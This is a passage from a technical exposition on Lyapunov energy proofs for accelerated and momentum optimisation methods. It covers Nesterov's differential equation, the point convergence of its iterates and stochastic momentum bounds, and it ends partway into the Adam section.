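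At a turning point the particle is about to move downhill. The product of position and velocity registers this. Let d = x − x*. When ẋ = 0, the derivative of dᵀẋ is −∇f(x)ᵀd, which is negative for a strongly convex loss away from the minimum. Adding a small multiple of this cross term therefore makes the energy fall where it previously stalled. For friction γ = √μ, the energy that Walton used for noisy heavy ball contains such a term:

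V = f(x) − f* + ½‖ẋ‖² + (√μ/2)dᵀẋ + (μ/4)‖d‖².

| Term of V | Its derivative |
|---|---|
| f(x) − f* | ∇fᵀẋ |
| ½‖ẋ‖² | −√μ‖ẋ‖² − ∇fᵀẋ |
| (√μ/2)dᵀẋ | (√μ/2)‖ẋ‖² − (μ/2)dᵀẋ − (√μ/2)∇fᵀd |
| (μ/4)‖d‖² | (μ/2)dᵀẋ |

The last term of V is there to cancel the dᵀẋ that friction produces. The sum is −(√μ/2)(‖ẋ‖² + ∇fᵀd), and strong convexity gives

dV/dt ≤ −(√μ/2)(‖ẋ‖² + f(x) − f* + (μ/2)‖d‖²).

The bracket exceeds V by ¼‖ẋ‖² + ¼‖ẋ − √μd‖², so dV/dt ≤ −(√μ/2)V. Completing the square also shows that V is at least f(x) − f*. A particle that starts at rest has V(0) ≤ 1.5(f(x₀) − f*), and therefore

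f(x(t)) − f* ≤ 1.5e^(−√μt/2)(f(x₀) − f*).

Raising the friction to γ = 2√μ improves the guarantee. A similar calculation shows that f(x) − f* + (μ/2)‖d + ẋ/√μ‖² then decays at rate √μ. No other constant friction gives faster convergence on quadratics whose smallest curvature is μ. Below 2√μ the oscillations die out more slowly, and above it the particle moves slowly along the flattest direction. Siegel (2019), in *Accelerated First-Order Methods*, gives a physical explanation of why 2√μ is best.

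The particle's gain over gradient flow appears when we convert time to steps at η = 1/L. After k steps, gradient flow has run for k/L units of time and the particle for k/√L. Their guaranteed decay factors are e^(−2k/κ) and e^(−k/√κ) respectively. At κ = 10,000, the particle's exponent is 50 times as large in magnitude.

### The energy for friction 3/t

Without strong convexity, the energy must carry a weight that grows with time, as the sum t(f − f*) + ½‖x − x*‖² did for gradient flow. The useful point to track is not x but a point ahead of it, z = x + (t/2)ẋ. Its velocity is

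ż = (3/2)ẋ + (t/2)ẍ = (3/2)ẋ − (3/2)ẋ − (t/2)∇f(x) = −(t/2)∇f(x).

Friction 3/t makes the velocity terms cancel, so the gradient alone moves z. Su and colleagues use the energy

E = t²(f(x) − f*) + 2‖x − x* + (t/2)ẋ‖².

Differentiating the first part gives 2t(f − f*) + t²∇fᵀẋ. The second gives 4(d + (t/2)ẋ)ᵀ(−(t/2)∇f) = −2t∇fᵀd − t²∇fᵀẋ. The t² terms cancel, which leaves

dE/dt = 2t[(f(x) − f*) − ∇f(x)ᵀd] ≤ 0,

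by the tangent inequality. E starts at 2‖x₀ − x*‖² and is at least t²(f − f*), so

f(x(t)) − f* ≤ 2‖x₀ − x*‖²/t².

At t = k/√L, this bound becomes 2L‖x₀ − x*‖²/k². The bound for gradient descent, L‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2k), is 250 times larger after 1,000 steps. The constant 2 is the best possible because, on a loss that equals x for x ≥ 0, the solution is x₀ − t²/8 until it reaches the origin, and t² times the excess loss equals 2x₀² at t = 2√x₀.

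The same calculation shows where the 3 comes from. For friction r/t, track x + tẋ/(r − 1) and weight its squared distance to x* by (r − 1)²/2. For r ≥ 3 the result is

dE/dt ≤ −(r − 3)t(f(x) − f*).

The guaranteed constant becomes (r − 1)²/2, which is smallest at r = 3. For r < 3 the argument fails, and so does the rate. With r = 1 and f = x²/2, Su and colleagues find that t²(f − f*) grows without limit. At r = 3 the right-hand side is zero, so the energy decreases only by the slack in the tangent inequality. The lack of any further decrease became the obstacle to proving that the iterates converge to a single point.

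Friction that dies away wastes strong convexity. On a quadratic with friction 3/t, the excess loss falls only like 1/t³, not exponentially. Tabei and Tanaka study friction r/t on strongly convex losses with an energy built on

f(x) − f* − ((r² − 3r)/(9t²))‖d‖²

in place of the excess loss. For r > 3 this quantity can be negative early in the run, but strong convexity makes it non-negative once t exceeds √(2r²/(9μ)). The energy also falls from then on, and a separate estimate of ‖d‖² turns the result into a rate of t^(−2r/3). Their earlier computer search, without the subtracted term, had reached only t^(−(r+1)/2). At r = 9 the exponent improves from 5 to 6. For friction r/t^α with 0 < α < 1 they obtain exp(−(2/3)rt^(1−α)/(1 − α)). This is eventually slower than e^(−√μt), but nobody needs to know μ to set the friction. If μ is known, *A unified continuous-discrete framework for Nesterov acceleration*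 (2026) gives frictions that settle at 2√μ and, in the limit of vanishing μ, become γ/t with γ ≥ 3. They achieve the better of the rates 1/t² and e^(−√μt).

### One energy for a whole family

Wilson, Recht and Jordan (2021), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Accelerated Methods in Optimization*, showed that these energies follow one pattern. Choose any increasing function A(t) and let

z = x + (A/A′)ẋ, ż = −A′∇f(x), E = A(f(x) − f*) + ½‖z − x*‖².

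Then dE/dt = A′(f − f*) + A∇fᵀẋ − A′∇fᵀ(z − x*). Substituting the definition of z cancels the two ∇fᵀẋ terms, leaving A′[(f − f*) − ∇fᵀd] ≤ 0. Hence f(x(t)) − f* ≤ E(0)/A(t). With A = t²/4, this is the energy of Su and colleagues divided by four. For strongly convex losses, the matching energy is E = A(f − f* + (μ/2)‖z − x*‖²) with A = e^(√μt), which gives friction 2√μ. Wilson and colleagues derive both families of equations from Lagrangians, the functions physicists use to derive equations of motion, and replace the squared distance with more general measures of distance.

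Wilson and colleagues also connected the energies to Nesterov's proof technique, estimate sequences, which researchers had long found hard to interpret. An estimate sequence consists of simple functions φₖ whose minimum never falls below f(xₖ), while φₖ comes ever closer to lying below f. Wilson and colleagues showed that for the standard choice, φₖ(x) = f(xₖ) + ‖x − zₖ‖²/(2Aₖ), the conditions on φₖ are equivalent to E not increasing.

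### Any rate is available in continuous time

Changing A changes only the speed at which the flow follows the same trajectory. The proof works for every increasing A, so in continuous time it gives arbitrarily fast rates, such as t⁻¹⁰ or exponential convergence without strong convexity. These rates don't make the algorithm faster, because it must take shorter steps to follow a faster flow.

*Essential Convergence Rates of Continuous-Time Models for Optimization Methods* (Ushiyama, Sato and Matsuo, 2025) illustrates this with the equation ẋ = −t∇f(x). It follows the same path as gradient flow, but its excess loss falls like 1/t², as fast as for Nesterov's equation. Suppose we speed up gradient flow on a quadratic by a factor r, so that ẋ = −rλx. The explicit Euler method, which moves in a straight line along the current velocity for a time h, is stable only if h ≤ 2/(rL), so k steps cover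 at most 2k/(rL) units of time. Over that time the excess loss falls by a factor e^(−4k/κ), which does not depend on r.

Ushiyama and colleagues address this by comparing equations on a standard clock, set so that the largest eigenvalue of the linearised system tends to size 1 in the worst case. One unit of standard time is then 1/L of the original unit for gradient flow and 1/√L for Nesterov's equation. The bounds become L‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2t) and 2L‖x₀ − x*‖²/t², which match those of the two algorithms with t replaced by k. Ushiyama and colleagues also prove that no rescaling can improve on this clock by more than a constant factor. For infinitely many step counts k, a numerical method whose stability region has radius R covers at most about Rk units of standard time in k steps. The theorem assumes that the method keeps its steps within that region and that the clock only speeds up or only slows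 down.

The constant factor can still matter. The optimized gradient method, which researchers found by computer, has the same limiting equation as Nesterov's method up to a rescaling of time. The two methods differ only in their discretisation, but the optimized gradient method's bound is half as large.

Some apparent improvements also disappear on the standard clock. If the gradient in Nesterov's equation is taken at x + bẋ, a known bound on the smallest squared gradient norm so far is proportional to 1/(bt³), which falls as b grows. For large b, however, the largest eigenvalue is about bL, so on the standard clock the bound grows like b². The best b is of order 1/√L.

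### Losing acceleration on the way back

A differential equation that converges quickly can still give a poor algorithm when discretised. On a quadratic of curvature λ > γ²/4, explicit Euler with step h, applied to the particle with friction γ, multiplies the size of the oscillation by √(1 − γh + h²λ) at each step, so it is stable only if h < γ/λ. With γ = 2√μ and curvatures up to L, that means h < 2√μ/L. Acceleration needs h of about 1/√L, which is √κ/2 times larger. At the largest stable step, the guaranteed factor after k steps is e^(−2k/κ), the same as for gradient flow, so momentum gives no speedup. With friction 3/t, the method becomes unstable for any fixed h once t exceeds 3/(hλ).

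The step counts below are for reducing the excess loss u²/2 + 50v² (μ = 1, L = 100) to a thousandth of its initial value, starting from (1, 0).

| Method | Settings | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | η = 0.01 | 344 |
| Explicit Euler, friction 2 | h = 0.01 | 528 |
| Explicit Euler, friction 2 | h = 0.1 | diverges if v ≠ 0 at the start |
| Heavy ball | η = 0.01, β = 0.8 | 55 |
| Nesterov | η = 0.01, β = 0.82 | 50 |

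Heavy ball with these settings discretises the same equation with the same step h = 0.1. It differs from explicit Euler only in updating the position with the new velocity instead of the old one. This change is enough for convergence on quadratics, but heavy ball can fail to converge on other strongly convex losses. Nesterov's method has the same limiting equation, as Wilson and colleagues point out, so the limit cannot explain why Nesterov's method converges on those losses when heavy ball may not.

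The difference is a term of order √η. The gradient at the extrapolated point is approximately ∇f(x) + β√η∇²f(x)ẋ, and the second term acts as extra friction that is strongest in steep directions. In the valley, it adds roughly 8 to the friction along v and 0.08 along u. *The Dynamical Anatomy of Anderson Acceleration* (Chen, Jiang and Vuik, 2025) describes such curvature-dependent friction as a way to stabilise explicit schemes. This friction takes little extra computation, since the difference between two successive gradients already approximates ∇²f(x)ẋ.

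Wilson and colleagues let the energy guide the discretisation. An implicit Euler step, which uses the velocity at the end of the step, keeps E from rising for any increasing sequence Aₖ. But each such step is typically as hard as the original minimisation problem. Their practical version makes z explicit and adds a gradient step. With aₖ = Aₖ₊₁ − Aₖ,

yₖ = (Aₖxₖ + aₖzₖ)/Aₖ₊₁, xₖ₊₁ = yₖ − η∇f(yₖ), zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − aₖ∇f(yₖ).

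The energy is Eₖ = Aₖ(f(xₖ) − f*) + ½‖zₖ − x*‖². Write g for ∇f(yₖ). The proof that it does not rise takes four steps:

1. The distance term changes by −aₖgᵀ(zₖ − x*) + (aₖ²/2)‖g‖².
2. By the definition of yₖ, aₖ(zₖ − x*) = aₖ(yₖ − x*) + Aₖ(yₖ − xₖ).
3. Convexity gives gᵀ(yₖ − x*) ≥ f(yₖ) − f* and gᵀ(yₖ − xₖ) ≥ f(yₖ) − f(xₖ).
4. For η ≤ 1/L, the descent lemma gives f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ f(yₖ) − (η/2)‖g‖².

Adding these up cancels all the loss values and leaves

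Eₖ₊₁ − Eₖ ≤ ½(aₖ² − ηAₖ₊₁)‖g‖².

The energy therefore does not rise if aₖ² ≤ ηAₖ₊₁. In continuous time A could be anything, but this condition lets √A grow by at most √η per step, so Aₖ is at most of order ηk². The choice Aₖ = ηk²/4 satisfies it and gives f(xₖ) − f* ≤ 2‖x₀ − x*‖²/(ηk²). For strongly convex losses, the analogous energy shrinks by a factor 1 − 1/√κ per step at η = 1/L. In the valley, this guarantees the thousandfold reduction within 73 steps. *The connections between Lyapunov functions for some optimization algorithms and differential equations* (Sanz Serna and Zygalakis, 2020) derives the discrete energy of a two-parameter family of Nesterov methods from matrix inequalities.

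### Non-convex losses and random step times

Step 3 of the proof uses convexity twice, first to compare yₖ with the minimiser and then to compare two points on the path. The continuous proof doesn't need the second inequality, because the chain rule cancels the corresponding term exactly. The continuous theorem can therefore hold for a loss that satisfies only the first inequality, even when the discrete theorem fails.

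Strongly quasar-convex losses are of this type. They satisfy, for some τ between 0 and 1,

f* ≥ f(x) + (1/τ)∇f(x)ᵀ(x* − x) + (μ/2)‖x − x*‖².

With τ = 1 this is the strong convexity inequality, but it only has to hold towards x*, so the loss can oscillate. Standard discretisations reach the accelerated rate on such losses only if the non-convexity is limited or each step includes a search.

Hermant, Aujol and colleagues (2025), in *Continuized Nesterov Acceleration for Non-Convex Optimization*, avoid the problem with a process that is partly continuous. Between gradient steps, x and z drift towards each other according to a linear equation. The gradient steps happen at random times, separated by independent exponentially distributed gaps with mean 1. The linear equation has an exact solution, so a computer can run the process without approximation, as a Nesterov-type method with random coefficients.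 The drift part of the energy obeys the chain rule, so a continuous-time proof carries over almost unchanged. Hermant and colleagues obtain the accelerated rate for strongly quasar-convex losses without the extra restrictions, improve the best known rate by a constant factor and weaken the assumption that the minimiser is unique.

The drawback is that the method is random even when the gradients are exact. The basic guarantee holds on average over the random times, although there are also high-probability bounds for individual runs. The argument does not show whether a deterministic method with no search and no limit on the non-convexity can achieve the same rate.

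### Do the iterates settle at one point?

A bound on f(xₖ) − f* does not show that xₖ converges. If a convex loss has a flat region of minimisers, the iterates could approach that region and keep sliding along it. Convergence is easy to prove for gradient flow, because the distance from the trajectory to each minimiser never grows. For Nesterov's method, the question stayed open from 1983 until October 2025, when Uijeong Jang and Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, settled it with the help of ChatGPT.

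Earlier work covered friction r/t with r > 3, where the surplus term −(r − 3)t(f − f*) makes the integral of t(f − f*) finite. A companion estimate does the same for t‖ẋ‖², and the two bounds together imply convergence. The surplus term vanishes at r = 3, which Attouch, Chbani and Riahi (2017) treat as the critical case in *Rate of convergence of the Nesterov accelerated gradient method*. Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, conjecture that the integrals may even be infinite at r = 3, in which case the earlier argument would not work there.

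Their proof uses the energy of Su and colleagues twice. The energy keeps the trajectory bounded, so it has at least one cluster point, a point to which it returns arbitrarily closely at arbitrarily late times. All cluster points are minimisers because f(x(t)) tends to f*. Suppose p and q are two of them, and let E_p and E_q be the energies with p and q in place of x*. Each is non-increasing and non-negative, so each has a limit, and so does the difference H = E_p − E_q. In the difference, the terms t²(f − f*) and (t²/2)‖ẋ‖² cancel. With h = ‖x − p‖² − ‖x − q‖², what remains is

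tḣ + 2h = H(t).

Multiplying by t gives d(t²h)/dt = tH(t), so h(t) is half a weighted average of the past values of H, with more weight on later times. Since H converges to some H∞, h converges to H∞/2. But h is close to −‖p − q‖² whenever x is close to p, and close to +‖p − q‖² whenever x is close to q. Since x comes arbitrarily close to both points at arbitrarily late times, p = q.

The argument does not establish a rate of decrease for the energy. It requires only that the energy has a limit for every minimiser, which is the part of Lyapunov's method that still holds when there is no surplus.

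Carrying the proof to the algorithm required few changes. The discrete energy is the one above, with Aₖ₊₁ = tₖ²/L and weights such as tₖ = (k + 2)/2. The auxiliary point satisfies zₖ₊₁ = tₖxₖ₊₁ − (tₖ − 1)xₖ. The difference of squared distances to p and q is a linear function of position plus a constant, so the same relation holds for its values at these points:

hₖ₊₁ = (1 − 1/tₖ)hₖ + (1/tₖ)Hₖ₊₁,

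where Hₖ₊₁ is that difference at zₖ₊₁, and it converges because both energies do. Each hₖ₊₁ is an average of its predecessor and a convergent sequence. Since tₖ grows no faster than k, the sum of 1/tₖ is infinite, so the influence of the start fades and hₖ converges to the same limit. The contradiction then follows as before. Jang and Ryu prove the same for the optimized gradient method.

They first worked with GPT-5 Pro on the continuous problem. By their account, about 80% of its arguments were wrong. They filtered these out and fed the promising ideas back until the model produced the final argument. The crucial idea was to subtract the two energies, which Ryu and other researchers had missed in earlier attempts. GPT-5 and later versions failed to prove the discrete result directly, so the proof had to go through the differential equation.

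Later, GPT-5 Pro produced what Jang and Ryu accept as a complete proof on the third try, from a single prompt with a hint to consider pairs of cluster points. The printed answer has a gap because it subtracts the integral of t(f − f*) from an energy and assumes that the result stays bounded below, which fails if the integral is infinite. The paper's own proof does not rely on that step. An earlier version of the paper also claimed partial results for 1 ≤ r < 3, a range that remains open, but Jang and Ryu withdrew them after finding an error in an argument the model had generated.

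After Jang and Ryu announced the continuous result, Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen (2025) independently proved the discrete one in *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes*. Their proof also covers FISTA, a version of the method for losses with a non-smooth part, and infinite-dimensional spaces, where convergence holds in a weaker sense. *Trajectory convergence and o(t⁻²) rates for Nesterov accelerated primal-dual dynamics* (2026) extends the two-cluster-point argument to constrained problems, again at r = 3 and without assuming a Lipschitz gradient.

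*Nesterov Flow May Travel Infinitely Long to Converge to a Minimizer* (2026) shows that a trajectory can converge to a point even if its length is infinite.

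## Momentum with noisy gradients

The momentum settings that speed up convergence with exact gradients also raise the noise floor with mini-batch gradients, because momentum carries each gradient's error into later steps.

### How momentum carries errors forward

Suppose the gradient at one step contains an error e. Heavy ball moves the parameters by −ηe in that step, by −βηe in the next, and so on. These moves add up to −αe, where

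α = η/(1 − β).

Plain SGD with learning rate α makes the same total move in one step, so α is called the effective learning rate. At β = 0.9, α = 10η.

Averaging makes each step less noisy. In *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD*, Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023) analyse independent Gaussian gradients with constant mean and variance σ². At β = 0.9, the variance of one heavy-ball step is 1/19 of that of an SGD step with learning rate α. But successive steps share most of their errors, so the errors accumulate. If the momentum starts from its long-run distribution, the variance of the position after 1,000 steps is about 990α²σ², compared with 1,000α²σ² for SGD.

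Lee, Zummo and Wu (2026), in *A Nonlinear Time-Series Theory for Constant-step SGD with Momentum*, give the long-run variance for quadratic losses. With curvature λ and constant noise variance σ², their formula becomes

ασ²/(λ(2 − αλ(1 − β)/(1 + β))).

The table evaluates it for λ = σ = 1.

| Effective learning rate α | SGD (η = α) | Heavy ball (η = 0.1α, β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
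| 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 1.0 |
| 2.1 | diverges | 1.1 |
| 10 | diverges | 6.8 |

SGD and heavy ball hardly differ at small α. Momentum helps once α approaches 2/λ, where SGD becomes unstable. Heavy ball with β = 0.9 remains stable on this quadratic up to α = 38.

On the valley u²/2 + 50v², with gradient noise of variance 1 in each direction, heavy ball with the accelerated settings η = 0.01 and β = 0.8 has a long-run excess loss of 0.030, against 0.0075 for SGD with η = 0.01. Lowering heavy ball's η to 0.002 reduces α to 0.01 and the excess loss to 0.005. But the error along the valley is then multiplied by 0.9896 per step, hardly faster than SGD's 0.99.

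### An auxiliary sequence that moves like SGD

Most proofs for noisy momentum follow a point slightly ahead of the parameters,

zₖ = xₖ + (β/(1 − β))(xₖ − xₖ₋₁).

Substituting the heavy-ball update, with mini-batch gradient Gₖ, cancels the momentum terms and leaves

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − αGₖ.

This is an SGD step with learning rate α, except that Gₖ is the gradient at xₖ rather than zₖ. The proof therefore has to bound the distance between the two points, which is β/(1 − β) times the last displacement.

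Defazio (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Momentum in Non-Convex Optimization*, treats z as part of the algorithm and writes xₖ₊₁ = βxₖ + (1 − β)zₖ₊₁, so the parameters are a running average of the z sequence.

*Generalized Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum Methods for Smooth Optimization* (Wang and Yurtsever, 2026) extends the technique to updates that combine a fresh gradient step of size ζ with a step of size ω along the averaged gradient. Heavy ball has ζ = 0, and Nesterov's method has ω = βζ/(1 − β). A suitably corrected z again moves like SGD, with learning rate ζ + ω.

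### A full proof for non-convex losses

Defazio's proof assumes that f is L-smooth and bounded below by f*, and that E‖Gₖ‖² ≤ M² at every step. Let r = β/(1 − β) and dₖ = xₖ − xₖ₋₁, so that zₖ = xₖ + rdₖ, and start with d₀ = 0. For constant η and β, the Lyapunov function is, up to a constant factor,

Vₖ = f(zₖ) − f* + αLr(f(xₖ₋₁) − f*) + (L/(2(1 − β)²))‖dₖ‖².

The proof bounds the parts of V separately and adds the results.

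1. The descent lemma at zₖ gives E[f(zₖ₊₁)] ≤ f(zₖ) − α∇f(zₖ)ᵀ∇f(xₖ) + Lα²M²/2.
2. The inner product equals ½‖∇f(zₖ)‖² + ½‖∇f(xₖ)‖² − ½‖∇f(zₖ) − ∇f(xₖ)‖². By smoothness, the last squared norm is at most L²r²‖dₖ‖². Evaluating the gradient at xₖ therefore adds at most (α/2)L²r²‖dₖ‖² to the bound.
3. The displacement obeys dₖ₊₁ = (1 − β)(rdₖ − αGₖ). Hence E‖dₖ₊₁‖²/(1 − β)² ≤ r²‖dₖ‖² − 2αr∇f(xₖ)ᵀdₖ + α²M².
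4. Smoothness gives −∇f(xₖ)ᵀdₖ ≤ f(xₖ₋₁) − f(xₖ) + (L/2)‖dₖ‖². The middle term of V absorbs the difference of losses.

Adding these inequalities gives

E[Vₖ₊₁] ≤ Vₖ − (α/2)(‖∇f(xₖ)‖² + ‖∇f(zₖ)‖²) + Lα²M² − (L/2)(1 + 2r − αLr(1 + r))‖dₖ‖².

The displacement term can help only if αL ≤ (1 − β²)/β, which is about 0.21 at β = 0.9. This limit follows from the step inequality in Defazio's paper, but the paper states a limit that is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − β)² and concludes that momentum tolerates learning rates above 2/L.

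Summing over T steps yields

(1/T) Σ ½E(‖∇f(xₖ)‖² + ‖∇f(zₖ)‖²) ≤ (f(x₀) − f*)/(αT) + Lr(f(x₀) − f*)/T + αLM².

With α proportional to 1/√T, the bound is of order 1/√T, as for SGD. Momentum doubles the noise term and adds the middle term, which shrinks faster than the others as T grows. For L = M = f(x₀) − f* = 1, β = 0.9 and 10,000 steps, the best bound is 0.021, compared with 0.014 for SGD.

The doubling comes partly from dropping the negative displacement term. Defazio shows that keeping it cancels nearly all the extra noise if new gradients are uncorrelated with the accumulated momentum. If the two point the same way, as they may early in training, the bound for momentum is better than the one for SGD. On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this benefit appeared only within the first epoch (one pass through the data). Switching momentum off after that epoch did not reduce the final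 test accuracy.

In an earlier proof, Yanli Liu and colleagues add a weighted sum of all past squared displacements to f(z) − f*. Defazio needs only the latest squared displacement and obtains a tighter bound.

### Changing the learning rate and batch size

Changing the learning rate changes the weights in V, which can make V jump. Defazio avoids part of the jump by keeping r/α constant. Starting from β = 0.9, cutting α tenfold then requires lowering β to 0.47 and reducing η by only about half. A sudden change still violates the conditions of the proof, and in training on CIFAR-10 it produced a spike in the loss. Changing the settings by a factor of 1.0005 per step removed the spike.

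Kondo and Iiduka (2025), in *Accelerating SGDM via Learning Rate and Batch Size Schedules*, use a simpler function without z. They write heavy ball as

mₖ₊₁ = βmₖ + (1 − β)Gₖ, xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − αmₖ₊₁,

and take V = f(x) + A‖m‖². The descent lemma produces the cross term −αβ∇fᵀm, which can have either sign. Expanding ‖mₖ₊₁‖² produces the same product with a positive sign, and the two cancel exactly for A = α/(2(1 − β)) − Lα²/2. If σ² bounds the variance of one example's gradient and B is the batch size, the drift then satisfies

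E[Vₖ₊₁] ≤ Vₖ − (α(1 − β)/2)(‖∇f(xₖ)‖² − σ²/B).

This holds for a constant α up to (1 + β)/L, nine times the limit in Defazio's proof at β = 0.9, but the noise term is proportional to α rather than α². Dividing by α when summing therefore leaves a floor of σ²/B on the squared gradient norm, however small the learning rate. Kondo and Iiduka attribute this floor to their analysis rather than to the method. Defazio's energy does not produce this floor.

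Their bound does go to zero if the batch size grows. When B doubles at regular intervals, the sum of 1/B over all steps is finite, and the bound on the squared gradient norm falls like 1/T. T is the number of steps, however, and later steps use more examples. Raising the learning rate along with the batch size makes the bound fall faster still. The proof allows α to grow by a factor of less than 1/β² per step, which is 1.23 at β = 0.9 and 1.02 at β = 0.99. In their experiments, increasing the batch size while warming up the learning rate reduced the gradient norm fastest.

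### Convex losses

For convex losses and constant settings with ζ ≤ 1/L and ζ + ω ≤ 1/L, Wang and Yurtsever bound the expected excess loss of the average iterate after t steps by

‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2(ζ + ω)t) + β(f(x₀) − f*)/((1 − β)t) + (3βζ/(2(1 − β)) + (ζ + ω)/2)σ².

Here σ² is the variance of the mini-batch gradient. The bound is smallest at β = 0, where the method is plain SGD. For heavy ball, momentum changes only the middle term. For Nesterov's method at β = 0.9, the noise term is 3.7 times SGD's at the same effective learning rate.

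Wang and Yurtsever prove a rate of order 1/t² + σ/√t for momentum with settings that vary during the run, compared with 1/t + σ/√t for SGD. Momentum therefore speeds up the decay of the initial error but not the averaging of noise. If all other constants equal 1, both expressions are about 0.01 after 10,000 steps for σ = 1. For σ = 0.001, they are 0.00001 with momentum and 0.00011 without.

### Strongly convex losses

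Gallon and Jentzen (2026), in *Strong error analysis for the stochastic momentum optimizer*, study the distance to the minimiser. They assume that

∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x*) ≥ c max{‖x − x*‖², ‖∇f(x)‖²}

for some c > 0, which holds with c = min(μ, 1/L) for smooth, strongly convex losses. They also assume that the mean squared gradient of a single example stays bounded along the run. Let p = −m be the averaged direction of motion, so that xₙ = xₙ₋₁ + αₙpₙ. Their Lyapunov function is

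Vₙ = E‖xₙ − x*‖² + ((1 + β)/(1 − β))αₙ max{E[(xₙ − x*)ᵀpₙ], 0} + (2/(1 − β)²)αₙ²E‖pₙ‖².

The middle term is positive only when the run is, on average, moving away from the minimiser. Because the maximum keeps it non-negative, V always bounds the squared distance. For non-increasing and sufficiently small learning rates,

Vₙ ≤ (1 − (1 − β)cαₙ)Vₙ₋₁ + 2(2 − β)M²αₙ²/B,

where M² is the bound on the mean squared gradient.

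With αₙ = Γ/n^θ and 0 < θ < 1, the influence of the start decays faster than any power of n, and the remaining mean squared distance is of order 1/(Bn^θ). Larger mini-batches reduce only the noise part. With αₙ = Γ/n, the result depends on ρ = (1 − β)cΓ:

| ρ | Bound on the mean squared distance |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | order n^(−ρ) |
| Equal to 1 | order (log n)/n |
| Above 1 | order 1/n |

Gallon and Jentzen also prove mean-square convergence for every non-increasing schedule that tends to zero and has an infinite sum, so they do not need the second Robbins–Monro condition.

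These rates match those of SGD, but the constants are far worse. Even with μ = L = 1, β = 0.9, large mini-batches and αₙ = 1/√n, the explicit bound holds only after about 48,000 steps. The factor 1 − β in the contraction also seems to be an artifact of the proof. For strongly convex losses, Lee and colleagues find that at small α the distance between two runs on the same mini-batches shrinks by a factor of about 1 − μα per step, for any fixed β.

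### Noise that fades with the loss

Gess and Kassing (2023), in *Convergence Rates for Momentum Stochastic Gradient Descent with Noise of Machine Learning*, replace strong convexity with the PL condition and assume that the noise variance is at most a constant times the excess loss. The noise assumption fits regression networks that can fit all their data, in regions where the gradients of the individual outputs stay bounded. Both assumptions need to hold only in a region, and the bound covers only runs that have not left it.

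In terms of a time step h and friction γ, their method has η = h² and β = 1 − γh. For small enough h and a suitable γ, the expected excess loss decays exponentially in the elapsed time nh, and the parameters converge with probability one for runs that stay in the region. There is no noise floor. For κ ≥ 9/8, the rate comes arbitrarily close to

2(√κ − √(κ − 1))√μ,

which is the rate they obtain for the noiseless differential equation.

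When the loss is flat, this counts as acceleration per unit of time but not per step. Per unit of time, the rate exceeds the 2μ of gradient flow, which Gess and Kassing present as the advantage of momentum. But at κ = 100 and h = 1/√L, the largest step one could hope for, the rate corresponds to a 1% reduction per step, the same as the PL bound for plain gradient descent. So although noise of this kind preserves the rate of the momentum equation, that rate lacks the √κ gain available on strongly convex losses.

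### Constant-rate momentum as a time series

Lee and colleagues study a strongly convex loss at constant η and β. They reuse the argument for plain SGD that compares two runs on the same mini-batches, and measure the gap between the runs by

‖Δz‖² + (β/(1 − β)²)‖Δd‖²,

where Δz and Δd are the differences in auxiliary point and displacement. If this quantity contracts on average, the parameters and displacement together have a unique stationary distribution. The version of the theorem for noise of infinite variance uses a lower power of the distances. An explicit sufficient condition is α < 2μ(1 − β)/((1 + β)L₂²), where L₂ bounds how fast the random gradients change in root mean square. At β = 0.9 this limit is 19 times smaller than 2μ/L₂², its value at β = 0.

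As α tends to zero with β fixed, the difference between the final iterate and x*, divided by √α, has a Gaussian limit with the same covariance as for SGD with learning rate α. The result does not cover β tending to 1, which accelerated settings need when κ is large.

Lee and colleagues study that case using quadratic losses whose curvature varies between mini-batches. With η = 1/L and β = (1 − 1/√κ)², the distance between two runs shrinks at a rate of order 1/√κ per step if the variance of the curvature in each direction is at most 1/(16√κ) times its squared mean. If the ratio of variance to squared mean is ν in the steepest direction, no stable setting gives a rate above 4/(νκ + 2). At κ = 10,000 and ν = 1, this bound is 0.0004, compared with the accelerated rate of 0.01.

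Increasing the mini-batch size B reduces ν, but the required B can be very large. In a least-squares problem where each example reveals one of d coordinates, ν = (d − 1)/B. With d = 1,000 and κ = 10,000, the sufficient condition requires 1.6 million examples per step. At that batch size, fewer steps do not necessarily mean less computation.

### The marginal value of momentum

Wang and colleagues argue against using momentum at small learning rates. They prove that SGD with learning rate α closely tracks heavy ball in two settings. For about 1/α steps, even with strong noise, averages of smooth functions of the parameters differ between the two methods by at most a constant times √(α/(1 − β)). For about 1/α² steps, if the minimisers form a connected surface, both methods drift along it according to the same limiting dynamics, so momentum does not change which part of the surface the run moves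 towards.

The bound is weak at common settings. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.9, α is 1 and the factor √(α/(1 − β)) is 3.2, so experiments are needed to check whether the conclusion still holds. Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet with small and medium batches and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, on other tasks. Momentum brought little benefit in either case. It did help with large batches, because it allowed learning rates at which SGD became unstable. When they simulated the small-learning-rate limit of both methods, the gap shrank or disappeared, which suggests that the benefit comes from the finite step size.

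Later theory mostly agrees with the marginal-value result. The Gaussian limit of Lee and colleagues is the same with and without momentum, and the constant-setting bound of Wang and Yurtsever favours β = 0. The results that favour momentum require weak noise, nearly constant curvature across mini-batches, or an effective learning rate too large for SGD. Practitioners who train with large batches often use such learning rates, so the marginal-value result does not show that they can drop momentum.

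### Adam

Adam combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter, computed from a running average of squared gradients. Gallon and Jentzen note that the highest-ranked language models whose developers disclose the optimiser were all trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, or with Muon or one of its variants.

For each parameter i, Adam keeps an average mᵢ of the gradient with memory β₁ and an average sᵢ of its square with memory β₂. Its step is −ηmᵢ/√(sᵢ + ε), where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Standard implementations put ε outside the root and correct the averages during the first steps. Let η go to zero while a = (1 − β₁)/η and b = (1 − β₂)/η stay fixed. The limit is

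ẋᵢ = −mᵢ/√(sᵢ + ε), ṁᵢ = a(∂ᵢf − mᵢ), ṡᵢ = b(Sᵢ(x) − sᵢ),

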